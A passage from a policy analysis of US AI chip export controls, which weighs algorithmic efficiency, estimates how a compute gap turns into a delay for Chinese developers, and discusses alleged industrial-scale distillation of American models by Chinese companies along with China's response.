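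But companies with plenty of chips also try to use them efficiently. Google's researchers were building very large mixtures of experts several years before the chip controls, and DeepSeek cites their work. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, released in 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, fewer than DeepSeek's V3. RAND adds that if having less compute produced better ideas, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. The shortage probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on, but it does not explain most of the savings.

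For the controls to be self-defeating, the methods that Chinese engineers discover would also have to help them more than they help Americans. FAI compares compute to petrol. It says that if Henry Ford had found a way to make his cars go ten times as far on the same amount, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. DeepSeek published its methods, so anyone can use them. If a new method triples what each chip can do, a company with 10,000 chips gains the equivalent of 20,000 more and a company with 60,000 gains 120,000, so the larger company still has six times as much computing power.

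Defenders can overstate this point, because a sixfold advantage does not always matter. Someone who wants a model to find flaws in a hospital's computer network needs only one that is good enough for the job, and efficient methods make such a model available sooner. FAI accepted this for older models, predicting that any model at the level of the original GPT-4 would spread whatever governments did.

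FAI also predicted in January 2025 that the American lead in hardware would become "clear and compounding" as Chinese companies' older chips wore out. Nearly two years later, the hardware lead is clear, but it has not produced a growing lead in models on most public measures. Chinese companies rented and smuggled large numbers of chips during that time, so this result does not show what would have happened if the controls had kept those chips out.

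### How a compute gap becomes a delay

RAND says better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a Chinese company with 10,000 chips can train a model as good as one that an American company trained with 60,000 chips a year earlier.

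More generally, the delay in years is the logarithm of the compute ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly improvement. If both sides' compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales suggest, their effective compute grows fifteenfold a year (6 × 2.5), and the delay is shorter still. American companies had at most about six times as much compute as Chinese ones at the end of 2025. Without China's smuggled and rented chips, the ratio could have been nearly 14.

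| Yearly improvement | Delay with a sixfold lead | Delay with a 14-fold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold, RAND's rate for algorithms | 21 months | 30 months |
| 6-fold, the newer rate for algorithms | 12 months | 18 months |
| 15-fold, adding growth in compute | 8 months | 12 months |

The 8 months in the bottom row matches CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but this is partly luck. National totals do not show how many chips one company can use for one model, and the calculation assumes that both sides learn of every improvement at the same time. Still, the table gives a rough scale for the effect of smuggling and renting, which shortened China's delay by about four months on the bottom row's assumptions.

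The table also supports part of the critics' case. A sixfold lead in compute gives the United States 21 months at RAND's rate of algorithmic progress but only 12 at the newer rate. As algorithms improve faster, the same chip restrictions give the government less time, even if enforcement is just as good. To keep the delay constant, it would have to widen the gap in compute.

Both sides can cite *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

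A training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H100s about a month. At the end of 2025, China had access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, so its government could set aside enough for one such run. This supports the case made by critics of the controls.

Finding better algorithms takes many more chips, because researchers have to test hundreds of ideas and most of them fail. RAND compares this to a chemist trying many mixtures before settling on a formula, and notes that a company with more compute can test more ideas. If Kaplan is right about both algorithms and compute, the controls may do more to slow Chinese research than to prevent any particular training run. Kaplan works for a company that wants strict controls, but his statement about algorithms is more believable because it weakens that company's case.

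Chinese developers can avoid some of this research by reading what others publish. They can also learn from the American models themselves.

### Distillation

To distil a strong model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. If the answers include the strong model's reasoning, the second model can learn to imitate that too. Developers often distil their own models. DeepSeek, for instance, used one of its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning.

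On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They allegedly used intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' ban on Chinese users. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money.

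The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work. They also said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was misleading because it left out the true cost of the data the company had taken from American models.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-owned Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

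Chen and Li complain that the agencies published no evidence. In their advisory, the agencies list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but all three came out after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates to V3 and R1. Even so, the three newer models cannot be the reason the original V3 was cheap, though older ones on the list, such as GPT-4o, might be.

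The agencies make a more specific charge against Moonshot, that it took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was available to the public for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot was showing K3 at a conference by 17 July. That left little time to train on Fable's data, although developers usually do this kind of training last. If the charge is true, K3 scores close to Fable on the general index partly because it learned from Fable.

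Sources in a November 2026 Reuters report disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation probably cannot replace most of the chips. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text that V3 learned from. DeepSeek spent 96% of V3's chip-hours on pre-training, which a developer still has to do before another model's answers are of much use. Distillation can save the expensive research and experiments needed to find out how to train a model to reason or write software, which DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes.

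Distillation is the way around the chip controls that most resembles copying an encryption program. No goods cross a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. Once a company has the American model's answers, it can copy them for free and use them to train any number of models. The answers are also cheap to obtain, since ten billion tokens would cost $150,000 at $15 per million. The American company's chips produce the answers, so a Chinese developer benefits from chips it could not legally buy.

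Unlike PGP, an American model stays on servers that its maker controls. The company can close suspicious accounts, and the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers it gives to suspected distillers. Transfer stations make distillers hard to identify, but distillers need continued access because they can't use answers from last year's model to copy the new abilities of this year's. A developer that relies on distillation also needs someone else to build the better model first.
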